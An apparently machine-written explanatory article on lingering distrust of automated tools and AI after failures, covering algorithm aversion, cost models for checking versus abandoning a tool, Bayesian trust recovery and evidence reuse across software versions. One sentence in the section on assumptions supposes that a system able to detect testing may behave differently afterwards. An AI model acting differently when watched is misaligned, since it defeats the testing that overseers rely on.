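# Lasting distrust after AI failures: protective skepticism or costly disuse

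## The disagreement and its terms

People who have watched an automated tool fail often stay wary of it, sometimes even after the fault is fixed. Suppose a hospital runs software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and most of its warnings turn out to be wrong. The hospital replaces the software. A few days later, a nurse closes an alert from the new version without checking on the patient, because in her experience such alerts are usually wrong.

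Suppose a clinician ignores an alert from a new version of a program because an earlier version failed last year. If the new version works, a sick patient waits longer for treatment. If it doesn't, the clinician avoids an unnecessary trip and has more time for someone who needs it. Researchers in a tradition that grew out of work on pilots, ship crews and factory operators see this wariness mainly as the waste of a useful tool. Researchers in a newer tradition, concerned mostly with AI, see it as protection against the next failure. The two groups disagree about some facts, but they also use "distrust" to mean different things.

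### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is a person's belief or feeling that a system will do what they rely on it to do. Reliance is what the person then does with the system's output, whether they accept, check or ignore it. This distinction comes mainly from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a nurse may doubt an alert but act on it because hospital policy requires it.

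In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse, or overreliance, means relying on a system when one should have checked its output or set it aside. Disuse means neglecting a system that would have helped, usually because people trust it less than it deserves. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

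Both terms describe behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) follows this usage for language models, so a programmer who accepts generated code containing a security hole has overrelied, whatever he felt about the tool at the time.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Overtrust is the area above the line and may lead to misuse, while distrust is the area below it and may lead to disuse. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A person may trust each function of a system separately or trust the system as a whole, and may adjust that trust as capability changes from moment to moment or only over the long run. The nurse's trust is unspecific in both respects, because it applies to sepsis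 alerts in general and has not changed with the software.

Lee and See define distrust as trust that falls short of what the system can do, so on their scheme it is always an error. A nurse who ignores a useless alert does not distrust it in this sense, because her low trust is correct. Writers who defend distrust mean something else by the word, which explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two literatures.

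### The case that wariness is costly

Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which they trace to designers' tendency to neglect base rates. When the thing to be detected is rare, even a fairly good detector will be wrong most of the times it goes off. For example, suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a condition, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of true cases but also sounds for 10 per cent of the other patients. It will sound for 18 patients who are ill and 98 who are not. Staff who answer every alarm will find nothing about five times out of six, but if they learn to ignore it, they will miss 18 sick patients while avoiding 98 unnecessary visits.

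Parasuraman and Riley put much of the blame for disuse on whoever set the threshold. They also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who must work with it, and they warn that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Disuse can therefore do harm even when the operator has good reason for it.

The best-known evidence that people go wrong by their own standards comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of business school admissions officers. They used each applicant's file (test scores, essay quality, work experience and so on) to forecast the applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model built on past students' data also forecast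 these ranks.

Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results. A third made its own forecasts and saw both its own errors and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Before a round of ten paid forecasts, all participants had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. Each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

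The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also watched the human forecaster. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who watched both had seen the model outperform the human. The result held when the task changed to ranking American states by airline passengers, where the human forecasters' error was nearly twice the model's. It also held when the rival forecaster was another participant, so vanity about one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation. In the smaller of the two airline studies, however, the effect was not statistically significant among the people who had seen the model outperform the human.

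It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model after seeing its forecasts, which missed by about 23 percentiles on average. At the outset, they knew only that it was a sophisticated product of "thoughtful analysts". In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. The problem was how participants compared the model with the human forecaster. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves, and most of those who reported equal confidence in both forecasters still bet on the human.

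The study has two limits as evidence about lasting distrust. Participants chose within minutes of seeing the errors, and the model never improved, so the experiments show how wariness starts but not how long it lasts. Participants also couldn't see the model's forecast before deciding whether to adopt it, so they could act on a doubt only by dropping the model altogether.

### The case that wariness protects

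In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) start from the observation that relying well on a system means accepting its correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. More trust helps users accept correct outputs, but less trust does not automatically help them reject wrong ones, because it lowers reliance on both. If a tool gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, a user who distrusts it enough to accept only every other answer will avoid about five errors and reject about 45 good answers. She needs a way to notice which answers are suspect.

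Peters and Visser attribute that ability to distrust, which they treat as a separate dimension rather than the low end of trust. They borrow the idea from organisational research of the 1990s, which held that a person with low trust lacks hope and confidence, while a person with high distrust is sceptical and watchful. Someone can have high levels of both, as when business partners pursue an opportunity together while keeping an eye on each other. Questionnaire data give this view some support. The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation has twelve items, five of them about distrust, and researchers usually reverse those five and add everything into one score. A later statistical analysis found that two related factors fit the answers better than one. But Peters and Visser concede that the evidence for the two-dimensional view is thin even in organisational psychology, and their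 own paper is theoretical and includes no experiment.

An attempt to create useful distrust by telling people to be cautious had little success. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments from the psychology department at Paderborn University, in which 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time, then deteriorated in steps to 45 per cent, then recovered. The experimenters told half the participants beforehand to use the advice but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. These participants did no better than the rest. They gained slightly less from correct advice, and wrong advice harmed their performance about as much. Only one of the four experiments showed any benefit from the instruction.

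That result is stronger evidence against warning labels than against wariness. One sentence at the start of a session is a poor substitute for months of experience with a tool's mistakes, and it doesn't identify which outputs to doubt. Still, the protective view depends on people becoming selective as well as doubtful, and here they became at most a little more doubtful.

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) makes a different argument, which does not depend on the system making mistakes. The paper imagines software that estimates a person's future risk of a wide range of illnesses, which a health insurer uses to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified the software against every requirement anyone could think of. A customer distrusts it anyway, and Paaßen and colleagues think she may be justified, because the insurer has a financial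 incentive to overestimate risk (even if it never does so), she cannot see how the score is calculated, and perhaps a machine should not make such a weighty decision.

Better accuracy doesn't answer her complaint, which is about what the insurer does with the prediction. If she is likely to fall ill, a more accurate score makes her position worse, because the insurer can pick her out more reliably. This fits Lee and See's own account, in which people base trust on a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. A lower error rate is evidence about performance, so it doesn't address an objection to the purpose. A change in use, such as a rule that keeps the scores out of pricing, might change her mind.

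How far this applies depends on whose interests are at stake. On a ward where the hospital, the nurse and the patient all want sepsis caught early, a better alert does answer most of the nurse's doubts, provided she can see that it is better. Paaßen and colleagues accept that healthy distrust may leave useful systems idle, and they ask how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over it. They reply that the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI, given the record of algorithmic discrimination and surveillance. That judgement is about AI deployments in general and settles little about any one of them. Their narrower point, that a human overseer has to expect that a system might fail before she will step in when it does, applies more readily to individual cases.

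### Checking a tool and abandoning it

"Distrust" covers two different behaviors. In checked use, a person keeps using the system but verifies its output. In abandonment, the person stops using the system or stops reading its output. For example, a nurse who reads an alert and looks at the patient before dismissing it is checking, while one who closes it unread has abandoned the tool, even though it is still running. The hospital's log may record the same click in both cases.

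Much of the argument between the two camps disappears once it is clear that they are discussing different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants either rely on a system completely or abandon it, and showed that abandoning it lost money. Peters and Visser recommend being critical of a system's outputs while still using it, so both can be right about the same tool. The older literature made these positions easier to confuse. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance comes in degrees, but treat it as switching automation on or off to keep the discussion manageable.

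Paaßen and colleagues don't fit neatly on either side. Their distrust includes asking whether a task should be automated at all, so it can justify outright refusal. They also point out that many people cannot check a system's results. The insurer's customer cannot rerun the model, and an employee whose workplace requires her to follow a program's result may have to do so even when she doubts it. People in that position can only refuse the system or put up with it, because they have no way to use it carefully.

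Somebody who checks the tool's output also keeps seeing how often it is right, so her trust can rise when the tool gets better. Without that evidence, the opinion of somebody who has stopped looking can stay where the last failure left it for as long as she works there. But checking every output takes time, and where each check is slow and errors are rare, it may be more sensible to stop using the tool.

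Whether wariness in a particular hospital or software team was protective or wasteful is therefore a matter of fact, and four questions largely settle it. First, did the tool improve at the task its users needed done? A new version number is not evidence that it did, and low trust in a tool that is still poor is well calibrated. Second, could users tell that it had improved? An improvement that is clear in a validation study may be invisible to a nurse who sees three alerts a week. Third, which errors did users catch because they were wary? Errors stopped in time are easy to overlook because they leave nothing to see afterwards. Fourth, how many hours did users spend checking, and how many correct warnings went unread?

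## How long a failure should count: a calculation

After a tool fails, its user can keep relying on it, check its output or stop using it. The best choice depends on how often the tool will fail in future, which she doesn't know, and on how much harm failures do and how much effort checking takes, which she may know fairly well. A calculation can show roughly how much wariness a failure justifies, and for how long, though it can't settle a real case.

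### Relying, checking and abandoning

Suppose each use of the tool brings a benefit B, and the tool fails with probability p. An uncaught failure causes a loss L. Checking an output takes effort worth c and catches a share d of the failures. Compared with doing the job without the tool, the average value per job is B − pL for someone who relies on the tool, B − c − p(1 − d)L for someone who checks its output, and 0 for someone who has abandoned it.

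Let B = 10, L = 200, c = 3 and d = 0.9, with B, L and c in minutes of staff time or any other unit. Relying is then worth 10 − 200p per use, and checking is worth 7 − 20p.

| Failure probability | Relying | Checking | Abandoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | −50 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | −90 | −3 | 0 |

Relying on the tool without checking is best when the failure probability is below about 1.7 per cent. At that threshold, c/(dL), a check costs as much as the losses it prevents. Between there and 35 per cent, or (B − c)/((1 − d)L), checking is best. Above 35 per cent, the checks miss so many failures that the user does better without the tool.

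If the tool fails 1 per cent of the time, a user who always checks ends up 1.2 per use worse off than one who relies on it without checking, and one who has abandoned it ends up 8 worse off. If it fails 10 per cent of the time, a user who relies on it without checking ends up 15 per use worse off than one who checks, and one who has abandoned it ends up 5 worse off. On these numbers, always checking limits the loss from misjudging p to 3 per use compared with the best choice, as long as the tool is right at least half the time.

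That depends heavily on d. Checking can be the best option at some failure rate only if c is less than dB, so here a check must catch more than 30 per cent of failures. If it catches fewer, the middle range disappears, and the user should rely on the tool when p is below 5 per cent and otherwise drop it. Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants this all-or-nothing choice. In the Paderborn experiments, a warning to be cautious did little to protect people from wrong advice, which is a reason not to assume a high d. The formula also slightly overstates the value of checking. It counts the full benefit even when a check finds a failure and someone has to redo the work, and it ignores correct outputs that a wary user throws away.

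### How fast an ideal learner would recover

The user has to estimate the failure probability from experience. A standard method, the Beta–Bernoulli rule, treats her opening expectation as if it were a record of earlier uses. If she expects the tool to succeed with probability p0, and gives that expectation the weight of S uses, her later estimate of its success rate is

(S·p0 + successes) / (S + trials).

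Suppose p0 = 0.9 and S = 10, as if she had already seen nine successes and one failure. The tool then fails five times in ten trials, and her estimate drops to (9 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 0.70. She then needs forty successes in a row to bring the estimate back to 0.90, and a hundred to bring it to 0.95.

She needs forty more successes because she expected the tool to be right nine times out of ten. At that rate, each failure needs nine successes to balance it, so five failures need 45, and she has already seen five. She would need the same forty to return to 0.90 whether her opening opinion was firm (S = 100, dropping to 0.86) or weak (S = 2, dropping to 0.57). Higher expectations take longer to restore. If she had expected the tool to be right 99 per cent of the time, each failure would need 99 successes to balance it.

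Slow recovery of trust can therefore be rational. How long it takes depends on how often people use the tool. A nurse who sees three alerts a week needs about three months to see forty successes, while a programmer who sees forty code suggestions a day can see that many within a single workday.

With the costs assumed above, the five failures should greatly change the user's beliefs without changing her behavior. Checking was the best option when she thought the tool failed 10 per cent of the time, and it is still narrowly the best at 30 per cent. She would then need 340 successes in a row to bring her estimate of the failure rate below 1.7 per cent, the point at which she could stop checking. Someone who still checks after 300 uses without a failure may therefore be doing what an ideal learner would do.

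The rule assumes that the tool stays the same, so an old failure counts as much as a recent one. An announced new version is a reason to give earlier evidence less weight. Halving the weight of everything she knew before the change, including her opening expectation, turns 14 successes in 20 into 7 in 10. Her estimate is still 0.70, but it rests on less evidence, so restoring it to 0.90 takes twenty successes instead of forty. The weight of one half is an assumption. She should keep the full weight if the supplier has merely renamed the product, but the old record may be almost useless to her if the supplier has replaced the program entirely.

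Real users often don't follow the rule. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for people who rated an AI's accuracy after each trial. Their ratings did not change 67.3 per cent of the time.

### Rare failures with severe consequences

When an uncaught failure does great damage, the tool has to be very reliable before its user can stop checking. Raising L from 200 to 20,000 lowers the maximum failure rate for relying on the tool from 1.7 per cent to 0.017 per cent, or about 1 in 6,000. A user needs long experience with the tool to establish that its failure rate is so low.

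A tool that fails exactly once in 1,000 uses, the easier target, has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 uses without a failure. About 3,000 uses without a failure, observed closely enough that people would have noticed one, therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. If one failure occurs, the number of uses needed rises to about 4,740. A nurse who sees three alerts a week would need 19 years to see 3,000. A hundred such nurses would together see that many in ten weeks, so a hospital that keeps records can learn things about a tool's reliability that no single nurse could.

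These figures assume that nobody changes the tool. Usually somebody fixes the fault, which raises the question of how much more testing the repaired tool needs. Littlewood and Wright (1997) addressed this question in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The aim was 99 per cent confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (situations that require a shutdown). That takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure.

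If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to find and remove the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as brand new and repeat the same test, with no credit for its earlier successes. This also discards the evidence of the failure, so even software that never improves will pass if it takes the test often enough. Software that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands will pass about one attempt in a hundred.

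Littlewood and Wright keep the failure in the record. They start with no opinion about the failure rate, which in the Beta–Bernoulli rule means p0 = 0.5 and S = 2. One failure raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 6,635, a second raises it to 8,402 and a third to 10,041. Demands already completed count towards the total, so the test that follows a first failure is longer than the original if the failure came before demand 2,033 and shorter if it came later.

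They prefer to state the requirement as the chance of getting through some future period without a failure, which is what an operator mainly wants to know. A bound held with 99 per cent confidence doesn't show how bad things could be in the remaining 1 per cent. After n clean demands, the probability that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 clean demands, that probability is 99 per cent for the next 46 and 82 per cent for the next 1,000. If the requirement is 99 per cent for the next 46, a single failure roughly doubles the total number of demands needed, to 9,229. The table gives the number of failure-free demands still required after the fix under each approach.

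| First failure on demand | Same test again | Bound on the failure rate | Prediction for the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

With the prediction-based requirement, a failed test always makes the next one longer, even if the failure comes on the very last demand.

All of these figures are calculated as if the repair had not made the program more reliable. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. Suppose a program fails on 1 in 1,000 demands because it contains 50 faults, each causing one failure in 50,000 demands. Removing one of them lowers the failure rate by 2 per cent, which no user would notice. If one fault had caused all the failures, removing it would have eliminated them. A single failure looks the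 same in both cases. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Their model leaves out this possibility, and they accept that it is not conservative enough in that respect.

The argument for withholding credit is strongest when failures are rare. When failures are frequent, as with an alert that produces 98 false alarms in a month, staff can test a repair by running the new version on records from another month in which the old version did equally badly. They can then count the remaining false alarms and check whether the new version still catches the patients who were ill. If it removes four-fifths of the false alarms and misses no additional ill patients, it would be wasteful to keep counting the whole old record against it.

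### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Developers of self-driving cars have this problem on a large scale, because they update their software constantly and can't drive hundreds of millions of miles with each version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software, and says that for machine-learning components, data from earlier versions are probably unusable because the models are so hard to explain. Applied to failures, the same principle would forbid the nurse to count last year's false alarms against this year's alert, but it would also leave the new alert with no past successes to support it.

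Other researchers have looked for a compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs that she can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many fuller sets of beliefs are consistent with these, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

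*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and a widely cited RAND study found that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver would need only 69 million.

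The least favorable assumption is that a vehicle that misses its target is barely worse than a human driver, because luck is then most likely to give it a clean record. A vehicle as safe as a human driver has about a 47 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, while one that meets the target has a more than 99 per cent chance. A clean record over that distance therefore raises the odds that the vehicle is safe enough from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles without a fatality to reach the same probability, far more than in the RAND calculation.

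Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own if she is 99 per cent confident, and about 170 million if she is 80 per cent confident.

The last figure is more than version A needed. The assessor began with strong confidence in A's design, but for B has only the claim that it is no worse than A. If there is a 20 per cent chance that this claim is wrong, no record of A's, however good, can remove that doubt. An assessor with separate grounds for being 90 per cent confident in B's design could ignore A's record and ask for 69 million miles. In this calculation, the argument that the update did no harm matters more than the length of A's record. Zhao and colleagues warn that a general trend of improvement does not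 show that a particular update was harmless, because a system can improve over the years while some updates make it worse.

For some changes, there is unusually good reason to count the old version's record towards the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of a new version that consists of the old one plus an independent safety monitor. The new version should then fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. In such cases, a longer clean record for the old version always helps, but until the new version has a record of its own, confidence in it cannot exceed the assessor's confidence that the change was an improvement. Retraining a model offers no comparable guarantee, because the new model may fail on cases that the old one got right.

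Old evidence can count for much less than new evidence even when the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now has to drive in spring and summer. An assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. In this case, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios from the old season count as much as about 120 from the new one, a weight of 12 per cent. The weight depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, and the calculation does not yet cover software updates.

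In all these studies, the record carried over from A to B is clean, whereas a distrustful user has usually seen A fail. The belief that B is no worse than A is then of little use. If A failed 5 per cent of the time, B could fail at any rate up to 5 per cent, so it might be excellent or no better than A. A's failures are not strong evidence against B, but they leave the user without the early evidence of reliability that a good record for A would have provided. A cautious user will treat B as no better than A until B has a record of its own.

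The type of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. In one of their examples, restoring 95 per cent confidence after a single failure takes about a thousand times as many correct decisions when the assessor considers the type of failure as when she records only that a failure occurred.

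Under some starting beliefs, no number of correct decisions is enough to restore trust after a failure. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two errors, then in the worst case the monitor has just made that error and so cannot be a good one. With evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of error, a finite number of correct decisions is enough. These are worst cases, and a reasonable person need not share the beliefs behind them. But they suggest that a hospital should count missed patients and false alarms separately, since a long run without false alarms is weak evidence about the risk of another missed patient.

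### Conditions the arithmetic depends on

The calculation requires future uses to resemble the ones on record. An alert that did well in intensive care may do badly on a surgical ward, and a system that can detect testing may behave differently afterwards. Failures may also cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. They show that an assessor who allows for clustering can eventually lose confidence as a run without failures gets longer. Salako and Muhammad find a similar effect and explain that a long run without failures may mean only that conditions were easy.

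Clustering can also make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose the five failures in the earlier example all came from one broken data feed on one afternoon. Counting them as a single failure would be more accurate, and the user would then need four straight successes instead of forty to return to 0.90. People who remember a bad day as five separate failures will stay wary much longer than the evidence warrants, and they may be unable to learn of the common cause unless someone tells them.

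The calculation also assumes that users notice every failure. If they notice only half, they need about 6,000 apparently clean uses, not 3,000, to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Once a user starts relying on the tool and stops checking it, she sees only the obvious failures, so her record will probably look better even if the tool hasn't changed. Occasionally checking an output at random would correct for this with little effort.

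If the tool in the earlier example had failed seven times in ten instead of five, the user's estimate would have dropped to 0.60. Checking would then be worth −1 per use, and she would do better to stop using the tool. Without new evidence, her estimate would stay at 0.60, even if the next version were perfect.

But that comparison covers only one use at a time and leaves out what she could learn from a trial. Suppose a new version comes out and she tries it twenty times, checking every output. If it is as bad as the old one, she loses 20 in total. If it fails only 1 per cent of the time, each checked use is worth 6.8, or 3,400 over the next 500 uses. Even a 1 per cent chance of such an improvement would justify the trial.

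Where a failure could injure someone, twenty live uses may be too many. A hospital can instead run the new version in the background, with nobody acting on its alerts, and compare the alerts with what happened to the patients. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes that a company start by operating self-driving cars on a scale small enough to keep the risk acceptable, then expand as evidence of safe driving accumulates.

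## A laboratory aid that became perfect but did not regain trust

An ideal learner who has seen a tool fail regains confidence in it slowly, as successes accumulate. Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) found that real users may not regain it at all. In the first experiment of *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, participants judged which of two colors was dominant in each of 300 images, with an automated aid recommending an answer each time. The aid's accuracy rose from 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 100 per cent for one group, and fell from 100 per cent to 50 for the other. Trust in the aid fell in both groups.

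Only the first group's result is puzzling, and slow learning doesn't explain it. An ideal learner who again started out expecting 90 per cent reliability would see 50 images at each level, rising from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points. Her estimate of the aid's reliability would drop to about 57 per cent after the first 50 images, then climb to about 75 per cent by the end. But the experimenters write on a Dalhousie University website that the group's trust kept dropping for all 300 trials, even after the aid had become perfect.

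In a second experiment, Rittenberg and colleagues used an aid that improved from 70 to 100 per cent accuracy, and trust in it did rise. One possible reason for the difference is that a very poor aid does harm. According to research summarized in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time may leave people worse off than no aid. Someone who judges 70 per cent of the images correctly by herself would lose accuracy by following an aid that is right half the time, so she has good reason to ignore it, but she would lose none by following one that starts at 70 per cent.

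### Two repetitions of the experiment

Two of the same researchers have since rerun versions of the first experiment. For *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) recruited 139 people online and analyzed 80 of them, 40 in each group. They excluded the rest, whose own judgements were so poor that they had probably not engaged with the task. Participants played geological surveyors and decided whether images contained more blue or orange squares, which were split 51 to 49. After 25 practice images without help, they completed six blocks of 50 with an automated aid, whose reliability changed by ten percentage points from one block to the next. Every ten images, they used sliders to rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system" and their confidence in their own ability.

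Participants answered once before they saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Holland and colleagues could therefore measure reliance directly, by counting how often people who had disagreed with the aid switched to its answer. Rittenberg and colleagues had only the accuracy of participants' answers, which rose and fell with the aid's reliability. Accuracy is a poor substitute because it can change even when people's behavior doesn't. Suppose a woman who is right 70 per cent of the time on her own switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, whatever the aid's record. Her final accuracy will be 60 per cent with an aid that answers by coin toss and 85 per cent with a perfect one.

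This time trust stayed flat in both groups, at about the same level, so people who had started with a perfect aid reported no more trust than people whose aid was at first only as accurate as a coin toss. Reliance followed reliability, but only weakly. The share of disagreements in which participants gave way to the aid rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the worsening one. Neither trend was clearly significant by itself, but the difference between them was. That difference had a partial eta squared (the share of otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for) of 0.07, compared with 0.006 for trust and 0.27 for the accuracy of final answers.

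So people changed how they used the advice, at least slightly, even though their trust ratings stayed the same. Someone looking only at the ratings would have concluded that they had learned nothing.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then showed 80 people the right answer after every image. Even with this feedback, trust did not follow the aid's reliability, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The group whose aid started out perfect and ended up wrong half the time trusted it more throughout than the group whose aid improved. In the latter group, 50 correct recommendations in a row at the end did not raise trust ratings. The analysis appears to treat one person's ratings in different blocks as if they came from different people, so the gap between the groups may be less certain than it looks. But slow learning does not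 easily explain why trust showed no upward trend in the group with the improving aid.

### Why trust did not rise

The Dalhousie researchers suggest that participants abandoned the aid, in the sense used earlier: they quickly learned to ignore it and stopped checking how well it did, so they never noticed that it had improved. This explanation fits the first experiment but not Holland and colleagues' version, in which people with the improving aid did not switch to its answers less often over time. That version may also have prevented the problem, since it showed people each recommendation only after they had committed to an answer. A direct test would record whether participants look at the recommendation, for example by making them click to see it.

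The same researchers point out that nobody in the first experiment told participants whether the aid was right. Strickland et al. (2024) describe people learning an aid's reliability by observing whether each of its decisions was correct. Without that information, a participant can see only whether the aid agrees with her. If she is right 70 per cent of the time and her errors are unrelated to the aid's, they will agree on 50 per cent of images when the aid is right half the time and on 70 per cent when it is perfect. Each ten-point improvement in the aid's accuracy produces two more agreements in a block of 50 images, which she could easily miss. In the last block she will still disagree with a perfect aid about 15 times, and if she trusts her own judgment, she will count those disagreements as the aid's mistakes.

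Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would see a change twice as large. Holland and colleagues write that trust followed reliability more closely among Rittenberg's more self-confident participants. If those participants were also better at the task, the larger change may explain this.

Missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because trust did not rise when Holland and Neyedli gave participants feedback. They suggest that feedback at least stabilized trust, which had fallen in the original experiment. But trust was just as stable in Holland and colleagues' version, where participants got no feedback. To find out what feedback does, researchers would have to randomly assign participants in a single experiment to receive it or not.

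Growing self-confidence is the least plausible explanation for why people came to trust the aid less, because their confidence ratings stayed flat in both repetitions.

People may also have trouble noticing gradual change. The aid improved in small, unannounced steps. In the virtual-reality study *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), people's responses to changes in a robot's reliability also differed from what the probabilities would predict.

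The improving aid performed best after participants had spent the longest comparing blue and orange squares, so boredom could have lowered their ratings as the aid got better. A group whose aid never changed would show how much trust changes over time regardless of the aid's performance. Boredom alone doesn't easily explain why trust rose when the aid started at 70 per cent. The design also can't separate the effect of failure from the effect of a first impression. Holland and Neyedli's participants were as slow to lose trust in a failing aid as to gain it in an improving one. This looks more like a general reluctance to revise an opinion, which would also keep people trusting a bad adviser, than a particular distrust of machines that err.

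### Trust after a pump fault

In an older experiment trust did come back. Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant in which they could control equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. When a pump developed a fault, trust fell, and it then partly recovered. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to operators' ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give it in a form that comes, with rounding, to this:

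trust now = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Performance is a percentage of the best the system can do. Fault size is the gap between the setting an operator chose and what the machinery delivered, coded from 1 (a gap of 15 per cent) to 4 (35 per cent). The table shows how far below its old level the equation predicts trust will be after a fault coded 4, if performance stays constant.

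| Trial | Fault lasting one trial | Fault lasting five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Last trial with the fault | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| First trial after it | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Second trial after it | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Third trial after it | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Most of the lost trust returns as soon as the fault is gone, and the rest returns over a few trials. If production also suffers, trust falls further and takes slightly longer to return. The equation already used an operator's last trust rating and what had just happened, and Lee and Moray found that adding older trials did not make it fit better.

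An equation of this form always predicts full recovery if the plant goes back to working as before, because each trial removes 43 per cent of the remaining deficit. It can describe slow recovery but not permanent loss, so a good fit over a limited number of trials doesn't rule out permanent loss.

Trust and reliance also moved together more closely in the plant than in the color task. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that trust, self-confidence, and each operator's standing preferences together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. He also found that operators looked more often at automation they did not trust, so they were well placed to notice when it started working again.

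The pump fault was easier to judge than bad advice about colors. An operator who sets a pump to one rate and sees it deliver another knows that something is wrong, and she can see when the two rates match again. A temporary fault also interrupts a machine that otherwise works, while the aid in the color task was useless at first and had no earlier record of good performance.

Use may still recover more slowly than it falls. Victor Riley studied pilots' use of automation. Raeth and Reising report his view that pilots who can do a task by hand will quickly switch off automation that fails, and will be slower to switch it back on after it recovers. When Raeth and Reising adapted Lee and Moray's equation for combat, they also capped how far trust can recover and lowered the cap as danger rises. Riley's experiments gave this idea some support, but Raeth and Reising chose the formula for the cap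 themselves.

### Early errors and late ones

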